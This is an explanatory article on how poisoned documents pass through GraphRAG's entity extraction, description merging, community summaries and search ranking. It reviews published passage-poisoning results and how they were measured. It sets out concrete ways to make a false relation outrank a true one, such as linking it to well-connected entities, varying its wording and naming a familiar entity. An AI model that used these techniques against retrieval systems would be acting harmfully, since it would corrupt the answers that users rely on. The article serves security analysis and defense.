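# How injected text travels through entity extraction and community summaries in GraphRAG

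## How GraphRAG builds an index and answers from it

GraphRAG uses a large language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. Before anyone asks a question, the model reads the whole collection, picks out the people, places, organizations and other things in it, and notes how they are related. Software joins these notes into a graph, a network of named things and the links between them. In the original design, the model then writes a summary of each cluster in the graph. It later answers questions largely from the graph and the summaries, in some cases without rereading the documents.

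A false statement planted in the collection therefore reaches a reader only after a language model has rewritten it, often more than once. The rewriting could obscure the falsehood among the true statements around it, or it could remove the signs of a dubious source and repeat the falsehood in a confidently worded overview. The outcome depends a good deal on how the pipeline works.

"GraphRAG" can mean either a family of systems or the first of them, which Microsoft built. Below, "Microsoft GraphRAG" refers to that first system.

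### Conventional RAG and where it fails

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this limit by giving the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question. In conventional RAG, software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question into an embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and puts them into the model's context along with the question.

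Similarity search works when the answer sits in a few passages. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) proposed GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Every document bears on that question a little, and the question's wording doesn't help the search find the right passages. The search still returns a set number of passages, and the model describes them as if they were the whole collection.

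Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on a set of podcast transcripts (about 1 million tokens) and a set of news articles (about 1.7 million), with 125 broad questions for each. One language model wrote the questions and another compared the answers in pairs. GraphRAG's answers beat those of conventional RAG on comprehensiveness in 72 to 79 percent of comparisons and on diversity in 62 to 81 percent, while conventional RAG gave more direct answers. They did not test whether the answers were true. The questions had no reference answers, and Edge and colleagues left a comparison of fabrication rates for future work.

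### From documents to summaries

Three invented sentences, each a document of its own, are enough to follow the indexing process:

1. The Hale Company built Marlow Dam on the River Osk.
2. Marlow Dam supplies drinking water to the town of Ferris.
3. Ana Ruiz, the mayor of Ferris, opened the Ferris Museum.

The products below are typical of what a model would write for them, though the exact wording would vary from run to run.

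The software cuts each document into chunks, fixed-length pieces that the model processes one at a time. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens, with 100 tokens of overlap between neighbors. The default is 1,200 tokens in newer documentation for the software, a copy of which is hosted by Mintlify. Longer chunks cost less because they need fewer calls to the model, but the model misses more. On one test collection, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones. To compensate, the software can prompt the model to check for anything it missed and try again. Each of the three sentences fits in one chunk.

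**Extraction.** The model lists the entities in each chunk, giving each a name, a type and a short description. It then lists the relations between pairs of entities, giving each a description and a strength score. Sentence 1 yields HALE COMPANY, MARLOW DAM and RIVER OSK, with two relations: the company built the dam, and the dam stands on the river. Sentence 2 yields MARLOW DAM again and FERRIS, with one relation: the dam supplies water to Ferris. Sentence 3 yields FERRIS again, ANA RUIZ and FERRIS MUSEUM, with three relations: Ruiz is mayor of Ferris, Ruiz opened the museum, and the museum is in Ferris.

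Sentence 3 does not state that the museum is in Ferris. The model inferred it, which is a normal part of extraction. Edge and colleagues call extraction a form of abstractive summarization, meaning that the model writes down what it takes the text to mean and need not copy its words. In their example, a news item reports that Quantum Systems bought the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. In the extracted relation, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip *until* it went public, which is plausible but not stated in the item.

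The model can also extract claims, which are factual statements about an entity, with dates and a status attached. Microsoft GraphRAG leaves this option off by default.

The same entity usually turns up in many chunks, so the software merges entities with the same name and type and collects their descriptions in a list. It does the same for relations with the same source and target. The model then condenses each list into one description. Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* gives the aim as a short summary "that captures all of the distinct information from each description." No step checks that information against anything outside the collection.

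In their experiments, Edge and colleagues treated two names as the same entity only if they matched exactly. If one document had called the dam "Osk Barrage", the graph would contain two nodes for it. They expect such duplicates to do little harm, because two names for one thing tend to land in the same cluster and so in the same summary. They also weighted each relation by how often it recurred.

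After merging, the three sentences yield six entities and six relations. An entity's degree is the number of relations it has. The last column shows the result of the later clustering step.

| Entity | Description after merging | Degree | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALE COMPANY | Company that built Marlow Dam | 1 | A |
| MARLOW DAM | Dam on the River Osk, built by the Hale Company; supplies drinking water to Ferris | 3 | A |
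| RIVER OSK | River on which Marlow Dam stands | 1 | A |
| FERRIS | Town that gets its drinking water from Marlow Dam; its mayor is Ana Ruiz | 3 | B |
| ANA RUIZ | Mayor of Ferris, who opened the Ferris Museum | 2 | B |
| FERRIS MUSEUM | Museum in Ferris, opened by Ana Ruiz | 2 | B |

**Clustering.** Next the software divides the graph into communities, clusters of entities with many relations among themselves and few to the rest. It uses the Leiden algorithm, whose developers presented it in 2019 as an improvement on an older method called Louvain. A common yardstick for such a division is modularity, which compares the share of relations that fall inside communities with the share one would expect if the same entities had formed their relations at random. If the graph has *m* relations, and community *c* contains *L* of them and has a total degree of *d*, then

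modularity = sum over all communities of [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ].

In the example, *m* is 6. Community A has 2 internal relations and a total degree of 5, which gives 2/6 − (5/12)² = 0.16. Community B has 3 internal relations and a total degree of 7, which also gives 0.16. The total is 0.32. Leaving all six entities in one community would give 0, so the split is better. Leiden searches for good divisions by moving entities between communities, splitting communities whose members are poorly connected to each other, and then repeating the process with each community treated as a single node.

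On a real collection, the software repeats the procedure inside each community, producing nested levels that range from a few broad communities to many narrow ones. At any one level, an entity belongs to exactly one community. Edge and colleagues built a graph of 8,564 entities and 20,691 relations from the podcast transcripts, and one of 15,754 entities and 19,520 relations from the news articles.

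**Community summaries.** Finally, the model writes a report on every community at every level, with a title, an overview, an importance rating, and five to ten findings. It works from the descriptions, not the original documents. When a community has more descriptions than fit in the context window, the software prioritizes those of well-connected entities. At higher levels, it can replace the descriptions with summaries of smaller communities, so the model summarizes its own summaries.

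The summary for community A would be something like "Marlow Dam, which the Hale Company built on the River Osk, supplies the town of Ferris with drinking water", and the summary for community B would be something like "Ana Ruiz is mayor of Ferris, a town supplied by Marlow Dam, and opened its museum." The relation between the dam and the town crosses the boundary between the communities, so it belongs to neither. Both summaries still include its content because merging had already added it to the descriptions of the dam and the town.

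Community summaries can be much shorter than the source text. For the podcasts, 1,669 chunks became 1,310 summaries at the lowest level and 34 at the highest. Those 34 had 2.6 percent as many tokens as the source text.

Some provenance, the record of which document a statement came from, survives these steps. The software links documents to chunks and prompts the model to cite the entity and relation records behind each point in a summary. However, a citation lists at most five records and marks any others with "+more". To check a sentence in a summary, someone has to trace it to a merged description, then to every chunk that fed that description, and then to the documents.

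### Local search and global search

Microsoft GraphRAG has two main ways of answering, and they put very different material in front of the model.

Local search is for questions about particular things, such as which company built the dam that supplies Ferris. This is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two relations in a row, from Ferris to the dam and from the dam to its builder. Sentence 1 names the builder and sentence 2 connects the dam with Ferris, so a conventional search that returned only one of them would leave the model without one of the two relations.

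Local search first compares the embedding of the question with the embedding of every entity description and uses the closest matches as entry points into the graph, according to the code walkthrough in Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*. Mintlify's *Local Search* lists what is gathered next: neighboring entities, relations, any claims, summaries of the relevant communities, and the original chunks linked to the matched entities. Local search then ranks this material and trims it to fit one context window.

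In the default configuration that Mintlify documents, the search starts from 10 entities and 10 relations and can use up to 12,000 tokens of context. Half of that goes to original chunks and 15 percent to community summaries, which leaves roughly 4,200 tokens for entities, relations and the rest. A planted sentence can therefore reach a local answer both in its original wording, inside a chunk, and as part of a description or summary that the model wrote earlier.

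Global search answers questions about the collection as a whole, using only community summaries. Someone first chooses a level of the hierarchy, and the software shuffles the summaries at that level and packs them into batches. In the version that Edge and colleagues describe, the model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores it from 0 to 100 for how well it helps answer the question. The software discards partial answers that score 0, adds the rest to the context window from the highest score down until it is full, and has the model write the final answer from them. In the example with three sentences, a question about the main topics would give the model the two summaries but none of the original sentences.

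Microsoft's *Global Search* describes a slightly different arrangement, in which each partial answer is a list of points with individual importance ratings. In both arrangements, a language model rates relevance, so a false point that bears directly on the question can score as high as a true one.

Two settings affect how a falsehood can influence the answer. The first is the community level. Lower levels have more detailed summaries and tend to give more thorough answers, but they cost more to run. The second is whether the model may add its own general knowledge when it writes the final answer. Microsoft leaves this off by default and warns that turning it on may increase hallucinations. With it off, the model has less freedom to correct a summary using what it learned in training.

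The software has since gained more search methods. Mintlify's *Search methods* lists DRIFT search, which combines local and global search and generates follow-up questions, and basic search, which is conventional RAG included for comparison. Microsoft's *GraphRAG*, a post on "dynamic community selection", describes a form of global search that selects relevant communities instead of using every summary at a preset level.

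### Which systems write summaries

Experimenters also use two lighter systems, nano-graphrag and LightRAG. One of them has no community summaries, so results from it can't show how those summaries affect a falsehood.

nano-graphrag is a reimplementation in about 800 lines of code, not counting tests and prompts. It keeps the clustering, the community summaries and both kinds of search. According to nano-graphrag's *A simple, easy-to-hack GraphRAG implementation*, its global search considers only the most important communities, up to 512 by default, where the original reads them all. It does not extract claims. Each time someone adds documents, it recomputes the communities and writes the summaries anew, so a planted document can affect the summaries as soon as it goes in. By default a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, does the summarizing and GPT-4o writes the answers.

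LightRAG extracts and merges entities and relations much as the other two do, but it doesn't form communities or write community summaries. Neo4j's *Under the Covers With LightRAG* describes its "mix" mode, which runs two searches side by side. One looks for broad and specific keywords among the entities and relations and follows the links between them. The other is an ordinary similarity search with the full question. Like GraphRAG, LightRAG has modes named "local" and "global", but its global mode matches the broader keywords of a question to relations. An attack that succeeds in that mode is therefore evidence about extraction, merging and retrieval, not about community summaries.

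Even for Microsoft GraphRAG, results are specific to the version tested, because the defaults have changed. An older version of the documentation set the chunk length at 300 tokens, a quarter of the newer figure. Microsoft offers the code as a demonstration, not a supported product.

### The attacker and passage poisoning

Most studies assume an attacker who can only add documents to the collection or edit some that are already there. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a strict version of this attacker, who has a fixed set of target questions in one field, such as medicine or computer security, and adds text to an otherwise clean collection. The attacker cannot control the indexing, the retrieval or the model that writes the answers, and cannot see the clean documents or the graph. They have to guess what the graph contains from the wording of the questions,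 and may use their own language model to do so.

This is reasonably accurate for a collection that takes in web pages, wiki entries or uploads from many people, but less so for one where a few trusted editors control every document.

The standard attack on conventional RAG is passage poisoning, and the usual example is PoisonedRAG. A planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the search to retrieve it, and once in the context it must lead the model to the wrong answer. As Liang and colleagues describe the simpler, black-box form, the attacker has a language model write a short text that asserts the chosen wrong answer, then joins the question itself to that text so that the search will retrieve it. By default, the attacker plants five passages per question, each of at most 30 tokens, so that planted text fills several places in the search results.

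Attackers with access to the retriever can use a stronger, white-box form of the attack, in which they replace the question in the injected text with a string optimized for similarity to it. Liang and colleagues did not use this form against GraphRAG, because the extracting model often paraphrases or cuts such strings, and because local search compares the question with entity descriptions, not with the passages themselves.

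Passage poisoning also takes more work as the number of questions grows, because each question needs its own passages. The datasets in *GraphRAG under Fire* have about 300 questions each, so attacking every question in one dataset at the default setting means planting about 1,500 passages.

### Two definitions of attack success rate

Studies report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of target questions on which it worked. What counts as working depends on the attacker's aim. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do:

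untargeted rate = questions answered incorrectly ÷ all target questions.

In a targeted attack the system has to give the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose:

targeted rate = questions answered with the attacker's answer ÷ all target questions.

On the same set of answers, the targeted rate can be much lower than the untargeted rate. It can never be higher, because every answer that matches the attacker's is also wrong. Suppose a system gets 30 of 100 questions wrong before an attack and 60 wrong after it, including 35 where it gives the attacker's answer. The untargeted rate is then 60 percent and the targeted rate is 35 percent.

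The untargeted rate also includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. In this example, it would be 30 percent even with no planted text, while the targeted rate would be close to zero, because a system rarely gives the attacker's chosen answer by accident. Hard multi-hop questions and weak models raise the untargeted rate. Read strictly, the formula also counts a refusal to answer as a success, even though a refusal does not make the reader believe anything false.

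An untargeted rate of 60 percent in one study and a targeted rate of 50 percent in another therefore do not show which attack was stronger. Two untargeted rates are also hard to compare unless both studies report how often the system erred on the clean collection. Readers can then at least subtract that error rate to see how much the attack added, which was 30 points in the example.

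## What extraction, merging and ranking do to a false statement

Suppose someone adds a fourth document to the collection about Marlow Dam, containing only the sentence "The Corvin Works built Marlow Dam." This contradicts sentence 1, which credits the Hale Company. If the new sentence gets into the graph, it becomes a competing relation, which is a planted relation that starts from the same entity as a true one (here the dam) but leads to a wrong entity.

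Published code, prompts and documentation show what can happen to this sentence at each step, but not how often each outcome occurs, because the result at most steps depends on what a language model writes.

### Extraction

The extraction model reads the planted document as one short chunk. It may record a relation between the dam and the Corvin Works, and it may also include the false statement in its descriptions of both. It may instead omit some or all of the false statement.

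One possible reason for an omission is that the model looks only for certain types of entity. According to Mintlify, the default types are organizations, people, geographical places and events. A company and a dam should fit these types. A drug or a piece of malware fits them less well, so whether the model extracts a false statement about one may depend on whether the operator has changed the types to suit the collection.

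*Essential GraphRAG*, a Neo4j book that rebuilds the system step by step, describes an extraction prompt whose format for relations has no separate field for who made the statement or how sure they were. If the planted sentence began "According to a post on a local forum", the model could carry those words over into the description, or drop them and record the statement as fact. The optional claims do have a status field, with values such as "confirmed", but the model extracts claims from the chunks too, so the status can only reflect how the text presents them.

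Repeated extraction doesn't filter out falsehoods either. Microsoft calls each extra pass a "glean", and Mintlify's *Knowledge graphs* recommends at most one or two. The model doesn't re-examine what it has already recorded, so false statements from the first pass stay in the graph, and an extra pass may add others that the first one missed.

Liang and colleagues argue that true text offers some protection at this stage. When the original and the planted text appear in the same context window, they say, the model tends to produce accurate descriptions, even with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. They attribute this to a preference for reliable and coherent information. That is their interpretation of lower attack success rates, which are based on final answers. These rates don't show whether the extracting model dropped a false sentence or the sentence entered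 the graph and ranked too low to matter. The point about temperature doesn't help the explanation much either, because at zero a model gives nearly the same output every time, whether or not that output is accurate.

It is also unclear how often true and false text share a chunk. By default, Microsoft GraphRAG doesn't let chunks run across document boundaries, so a planted document gets its own chunks. The extracting model would then process the sentence about the Corvin Works separately from the one about the Hale Company, and the two could be combined only during merging or later. They could share a chunk only if the attacker edited an existing document or repeated the true statement in the planted one, or if the operator pooled several short documents into one chunk, which Microsoft suggests for material like tweets and chat logs.

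A planted sentence may be more likely to be extracted from a short document of its own than from a long one, because models miss less in short chunks and a one-sentence chunk contains nothing else to extract. Nobody seems to have measured this for planted text.

Mintlify's *Indexing pipeline* describes FastGraphRAG, a cheaper option that extracts entities and relations with conventional language-processing software instead of a language model. If language models do tend to leave out doubtful statements, operators who choose FastGraphRAG lose that protection at the extraction step.

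### Joining the graph

GraphRAG merges entities by name, so the names used in a planted sentence determine whether its false content is combined with accurate information about the same entity. The second and third sentences in the table are variations on the first.

| Planted sentence | Existing records it merges with | Where the model sees both versions during merging |
|---|---|---|
| The Corvin Works built Marlow Dam. | The dam | In the list of descriptions for the dam |
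| The Hale Company built Marlow Dam in 1957. (Another document gives 1931.) | The company, the dam and the relation between them | Potentially in all three lists |
| The Corvin Works built the Osk Barrage. (This is another name for Marlow Dam.) | None | Nowhere |

In the first case, the graph has two relations, one linking the dam to the Hale Company and one linking it to the Corvin Works. Because their endpoints differ, the software stores them as separate records with separate descriptions, and no step compares them. The conflict appears only in the description of the dam. In this respect, a false statement that names the wrong company is harder to catch than one that gives the wrong date, because a wrong date goes into the same relation record as the right one.

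In the third case, the planted sentence doesn't change anything the graph contains about Marlow Dam, but nothing corrects it either. A question about the dam can still retrieve it if the description of OSK BARRAGE is similar enough to the question. Edge and colleagues expect duplicate names to do little harm, but that presumably depends on the duplicates sharing neighbors, and these share none. An optional setting restricts clustering to the largest connected part of the graph. With that setting on, the Osk Barrage and the Corvin Works would not appear in any community summary, although local search could still find them.

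Two versions of a statement can also stay separate because their relations point in opposite directions. The documented rule treats a relation from the company to the dam as different from one from the dam to the company, even if the text describes the same event. The software ignores direction only later, when it forms communities and when it searches.

Repetition has little effect on the structure of the graph. Ten copies of the planted document still produce one relation, so CORVIN WORKS still has a degree of 1. According to Mintlify's documentation, the software also removes duplicate descriptions of a relation before the model condenses the rest. Repetition can raise a relation's weight, but according to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step (Part 2/2)*, local search doesn't use the weight by default.

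A filter for identical descriptions catches only exact copies, so it would keep ten differently worded versions of a false statement. Neo4j's book lists six descriptions that a model extracted for Orestes, a character mentioned in the *Odyssey*. The filter would remove the two that repeat others word for word, but it would keep both "Orestes is Agamemnon's son who killed Aegisthus" and "Orestes is the son of Agamemnon who killed Aegisthus". An attacker who varies the wording could therefore fill most of the list that the model condenses.

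A single relation is enough to bring a planted entity into a community. Under the modularity formula, moving an entity with one relation into the community of its only neighbor, instead of leaving it on its own, changes the total by

(1/*m*) × (1 − *d*/2*m*),

where *m* is again the number of relations and *d* is the total degree of the neighbor's community before the move. The total degree of a community that doesn't contain every entity is always less than 2*m*, so the change is always positive. With the planted relation added to the graph from the three sentences, *m* is 7 and *d* is 6, and the gain is 1/7 × (1 − 6/14), or about 0.08. CORVIN WORKS should therefore join the Hale Company and the dam in community A, where its description becomes possible material for the community summary.

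### Contradictory descriptions

With the planted document in the collection, the list of descriptions for MARLOW DAM might contain three entries:

- a dam on the River Osk, built by the Hale Company
- a dam that supplies drinking water to Ferris
- a dam built by the Corvin Works

The model now has to condense these descriptions into one. Neo4j's book reprints the prompt for this step from the original GraphRAG work. It includes an instruction for handling conflicts, "please resolve the contradictions and provide a single, coherent summary," and another to include information from all the descriptions. The template has slots for the name of the entity, or pair of entities, and the list of descriptions, but none for the source documents, their dates or their authors.

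So the model has to settle a factual dispute without any information about the sources. It could keep one builder and drop the other, leave the builder unnamed, or report that accounts differ. It could also write that the two companies built the dam together, which is false but satisfies both instructions because it is coherent and leaves nothing out. Reporting the disagreement would probably serve readers best, but an instruction to resolve contradictions makes the model less likely to do so.

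Several things could affect which version the model chooses. It might choose the one that appears in more descriptions. It might also draw on what it learned in training, which helps with famous facts but not with a company's internal records or an obscure dam. If the planted sentence is worded as an update to an older fact, the model can easily resolve the contradiction in favor of the falsehood. The prompt doesn't establish which of these matters most, and neither does Neo4j's example, because all the descriptions of Orestes agree.

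Neo4j's code condenses descriptions only for entities that have more than one, so the single description of CORVIN WORKS, "company that built Marlow Dam", would stay exactly as the extracting model wrote it. Heavily discussed entities could have more descriptions than fit in the prompt. Neo4j's book gives the example of Athens in a collection on ancient Greek history and recommends ranking or filtering the descriptions. This could remove a lone description, whether it is true or false.

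The prompt can also differ between installations. In the code that Mintlify quotes, the condensing prompt and the maximum lengths of the input and summary are parameters, so an operator could add an instruction to report disagreements instead of resolving them. LightRAG is separate software with its own prompts, so Microsoft's wording doesn't show how LightRAG handles contradictions.

### What remains of the source

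Condensing also makes it harder to tell where a statement came from. Each entity record in Microsoft GraphRAG keeps the identifiers of all the chunks that mention the entity, and relation records have a similar list. But the condensed text replaces the original descriptions, and the identifiers are attached to the whole record rather than to individual statements.

Suppose the condensed description of MARLOW DAM reads "Dam on the River Osk, built by the Corvin Works, that supplies drinking water to Ferris." The record lists the chunks from documents 1, 2 and 4, but it doesn't show that the claim about the Corvin Works came from document 4. If the operator later decides that document 4 is untrustworthy and deletes its identifier from the record, the claim stays in the description. To remove it, the software would have to condense the remaining descriptions again.

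The answering model may receive even less information than the stored record contains. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studies a LightRAG system that answers questions about UK building regulations. In the version tested, 1.5.8, entity and relation descriptions reach the answering model without any record of their source documents. A filter that withholds chunks from untrusted documents therefore doesn't stop the same content from arriving in a description, and the paper reports that this happened in practice.

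Microsoft GraphRAG stores chunk identifiers in its tables, but they don't necessarily appear beside each description in the answering model's context. Even if they did, they would only identify a set of chunks, not which chunk supported which part of a sentence or whether a chunk came from an official register or an anonymous upload.

Original chunks are better in this respect, because each one belongs to a particular document. The answering model can compare a description with some of the underlying text in local search, but not in global search.

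### How local search ranks what it finds

A falsehood that reaches the graph can influence a local answer only if the search selects it. The search first selects entities by their similarity to the question, regardless of their degree. Bertelsmann found that the code requests twice the configured number of entities, 20 instead of 10, in case some have invalid identifiers. In the walkthrough's example, 17 remained.

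Any relation that touches a selected entity then becomes a candidate. Liang and colleagues and Bertelsmann agree on the main rules for ranking the candidates:

1. Internal relations, in which the search selected both entities, come before external relations, in which it selected only one.
2. Among internal relations, the software adds up the degrees of the two entities and ranks the relations from the highest sum to the lowest.

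The two accounts differ slightly on how external relations are ranked. Liang and colleagues say these are also ranked by degree. Bertelsmann reads the code as ranking them first by how many links the unselected entity has to selected ones, and using the sum of degrees only to break ties.

They disagree more about community summaries. According to Liang and colleagues, the software ranks communities by how many selected entities they contain. According to Bertelsmann, it counts the distinct chunks in which a community's selected entities appear, and breaks ties with the importance rating that the model gave the summary. An attacker could raise a community's rank under the first rule by planting new entities that match the question, while under the second, repeating the same entities in more chunks would help too. Microsoft has changed other defaults between releases, so an operator who relies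 on either rule should check the code of the installed version.

All this material must then share a limited context. Bertelsmann gives the default share for community summaries as 10 percent of the context, not 15, which leaves 4,800 tokens for entities and relations. The software adds entity descriptions first and fills the remaining space with relations, so longer descriptions leave room for fewer relations. It includes each community summary whole or leaves it out. The pipeline documentation allows a summary of up to 2,000 tokens, but the space for summaries is only 1,200 tokens at 10 percent or 1,800 at 15 percent, so a summary of the maximum length would not fit under either setting.

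LightRAG uses different search methods, but Neo4j reports that it also gives priority to well-connected entities and relations.

### A worked example

The effect of these rules is easier to see in a larger graph than the one built from three sentences. Suppose the collection has grown, and someone asks which company built the dam that supplies Ferris. The search selects FERRIS, MARLOW DAM, RIVER OSK, HALE COMPANY and CORVIN WORKS, adds their descriptions, and has room left for four relations. The numbers here are invented, and the degrees include the planted relation.

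| Relation | Degrees of the two entities | Sum | Type | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLOW DAM supplies FERRIS | 12 + 15 | 27 | Internal | 1 |
| FERRIS lies on RIVER OSK | 15 + 10 | 25 | Internal | 2 |
| MARLOW DAM stands on RIVER OSK | 12 + 10 | 22 | Internal | 3 |
| HALE COMPANY built MARLOW DAM (true) | 9 + 12 | 21 | Internal | 4 |
| CORVIN WORKS built MARLOW DAM (false) | 1 + 12 | 13 | Internal | 5 |
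| ANA RUIZ is mayor of FERRIS | 14 + 15 | 29 | External | 6 |

The relation with the Hale Company takes the last available place, and the software cuts the one with the Corvin Works. The relation between Ana Ruiz and Ferris has the highest sum in the table, but it ranks last because the search didn't select ANA RUIZ.

Both relations about the builder include MARLOW DAM, so its degree cancels out of the comparison. The comparison therefore depends on the other two entities. The Hale Company has nine relations and the Corvin Works has one. Liang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why passage poisoning succeeds less often against GraphRAG than against conventional RAG. In their example, a planted answer about the Stuxnet malware introduces a new entity with few relations, while the true answer involves an established one.

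Degree measures how much a collection contains about something, however, and that is only loosely connected with truth. Several changes to the example would let the false relation in:

- **More room.** With space for five relations, both versions reach the answering model, which then has to choose between them.
- **A better-connected false entity.** If the Corvin Works had nine more relations, all with entities the search didn't select, its degree would be 10 and the sum would be 22. The false relation would then displace the true one, which has 21. An attacker can plant supporting relations for this purpose.
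- **A less-connected true entity.** If the Hale Company appeared only once in the collection, its degree would also be 1, and the two relations would tie at 13. The same tie occurs in the small graph from the three original sentences, where both sums are 5. Ranking by degree therefore gives little protection to a fact that a collection mentions only once.
- **A familiar name.** The planted sentence could credit an organization that the collection already discusses at length, such as an Osk Water Board with 19 relations. Merging would add the false relation to the existing entity and bring its degree to 20. If the search selected the board, the relation would have a sum of 32 and go to the top of the list, again pushing out the true one. This takes one sentence and no supporting relations.
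- **A different selection.** If the search selected CORVIN WORKS but not HALE COMPANY, the true relation would become external. The false one would then take fourth place despite its low degree.

The last change may be more likely than it looks. The Hale Company's description has to cover all nine of its relations, so only part of it concerns the dam. The Corvin Works' description comes entirely from the planted sentence and contains little besides the answer to the question, so it could be the closer match. The familiar name could be at a disadvantage, because the description of a water board with 20 relations might not resemble a question about who built a dam. Both points follow from how the search selects entities, but measuring the effects would take an experiment.

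The content of a cut relation can also remain elsewhere in the context. In the example, the search selected CORVIN WORKS, so the software added the description "company that built Marlow Dam" before it ranked any relations. The condensed description of MARLOW DAM may also name the Corvin Works. The planted document is a candidate too, for the half of the context that contains original chunks. Bertelsmann reports that the software orders chunks by how closely their entities match the question, and then by how many relations of the selected entities they contain. If CORVIN WORKS were the closest match, the planted chunk would rank first.

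The preference for high degrees therefore affects only one of the routes by which the false statement can reach the answering model. It may contribute to the lower success rates that Liang and colleagues measured, but it is unlikely to explain them alone.

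## Tests with passages written for conventional RAG

Liang and colleagues obtained those success rates by running the same passage poisoning attack against conventional RAG and several graph systems. Each of their four question sets had about 300 multi-hop questions. The Geographical set is based on Wikipedia pages about continents, countries, states, cities and landmarks. The Medical set is based on Hetionet, a database that links diseases, symptoms and drugs, and the Cyber-Security set on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Fixed sentence templates turned the records from both databases into text. The fourth set comes from MuSiQue, a public collection of multi-hop general-knowledge questions.

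Each question came from a path in the graph that GraphRAG built from the clean text. The path started at a randomly chosen entity and followed one relation to a second entity and another to a third. A language model then wrote a question that asked for the third entity without naming the second. For example, a path from Ferris through Marlow Dam to the Hale Company would give "Which company built the dam that supplies Ferris?"

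The attacked systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The larger GPT-4o wrote the planted passages, with the default of five short passages per question. The table gives the untargeted attack success rates in percent.

| Question set | Conventional RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | nano-graphrag | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| Geographical | 71.6 | 59.3 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
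| Medical | 69.5 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Cyber-Security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 63.2 |

GraphRAG "resists" this attack only in the sense that attack success rates for Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG are about 10 to 34 percentage points below those for conventional RAG. More than half of the attacks still succeeded on every set and every graph system, so a user who asked a target question was more likely to get a wrong answer than a right one.

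The graph systems also stay within about 5 points of each other on each set. LightRAG writes no community summaries, so summaries can't explain its lower rates. The two systems that write them did no better overall.

### Errors that were there before the attack

These rates are untargeted, so they include any mistakes the systems would have made anyway. Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the target questions each system got wrong before the attack. Their "clean accuracy" of 100 percent covers only questions the attack did not target, and it depends on whether key strings in the answers stayed the same. It shows that the attack had no side effects, but not whether the system could answer the target questions.

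The omission matters because of where the questions came from. GraphRAG had already extracted both relations behind each question, or the question would not exist. Conventional RAG had to find the right passages for a question that leaves out the entity connecting them, and it probably failed more often even on clean text. If *e* is the share of questions a system gets wrong before the attack, and *c* is the share of its correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, then

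untargeted rate = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *c*,

assuming that planted text never corrects a mistake. Suppose conventional RAG got 30 percent of the Medical questions wrong on clean text and GraphRAG got 5 percent wrong. The reported rates of 69.5 and 58.9 percent would then give a *c* of about 56 percent for conventional RAG and 57 percent for GraphRAG, and the apparent resistance would be gone.

The same reasoning can't account for the larger differences. If GraphRAG's clean error rate is again 5 percent, the attack would be equally effective on both systems only if conventional RAG's clean error rate were about 74 percent on MuSiQue and about 92 percent on Cyber-Security. So some of GraphRAG's resistance on those datasets is probably real.

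For the Geographical set, the paper also reports an untargeted rate of only 34.7 percent when a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote the planted passages. GraphRAG's error rate before the attack can't have been much higher than that, so the passages by GPT-4o must have added roughly 25 points or more.

It is also unclear what the figures count. In a later table on targeted attacks, Liang and colleagues give the same four rates for passage poisoning on GraphRAG. Both tables can be right only if every wrong answer on all four sets was the one the attacker wanted, with no ordinary mistakes or refusals. It seems more likely that one set of scores went into both tables. If those scores are for targeted attacks, earlier errors would hardly affect them.

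Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a protocol that would settle such questions. It compares clean and poisoned answers to the same questions and separates answers that endorse the attacker's claim from those that only mention it.

### Why the attack succeeds less often

Liang and colleagues propose three causes: omission during extraction, a preference for coherent text, and the low degree of new entities. The experiments do not isolate the effect of any of them.

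The paper does not report how many planted statements appear in the finished graph after passage poisoning, a count that would test for omission. It also describes the model's preference for coherent text but reports no measurements of it. A test of that preference would put a true and a false statement in one chunk and record which one the model extracts.

Isolating the effect of degree would require varying the planted entity's number of relations while holding the rest of the text constant. The closest test used GragPoison, the paper's own attack, and success rose with the number of supporting relations. But supporting relations also add planted text and more entities for the search to match, so the rise can't be attributed to degree alone.

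The sizes of the four graphs are another reason for doubt. Each relation adds one to the degree of two entities, so a graph's average degree is twice its number of relations divided by its number of entities.

| Question set | Entities | Relations | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1,876 | 823 | 0.9 |
| Geographical | 2,744 | 599 | 0.4 |
| Medical | 2,295 | 1,683 | 1.5 |
| Cyber-Security | 2,500 | 986 | 0.8 |

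In three of the four graphs, a newly planted entity with a single relation already has more relations than the average entity. By comparison, the podcast graph that Edge and colleagues built has an average degree of 4.8. The entities in a question do tend to be better connected, since the middle one needs at least two relations for the question to exist, and a few may be hubs with many more. Still, a typical true answer in these graphs is not as well connected as the degree explanation requires. The Medical graph is the densest of the four, yet GraphRAG's advantage over conventional RAG is smallest there. Four sets are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the degree explanation.

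The wrong answer also does not have to be a new entity. In Liang and colleagues' Stuxnet example, it is "User Training", which may already appear in a security collection as a recommended defense against many other attack techniques.

The test settings suggest a simpler possibility, that conventional RAG had less room for true evidence. The paper's appendix lists a query setting of 3 for conventional RAG and 60 for LightRAG, presumably the number of items each retrieved. With five planted passages per question, each containing the question itself, planted text could have filled all three places. GraphRAG had a 3,000-token context that included up to five relations and reserved half the space for original chunks, so true and false text were more likely to appear together. Running conventional RAG with ten or twenty passages would show how much of the difference comes from the graph, but Liang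 and colleagues do not report such a run.

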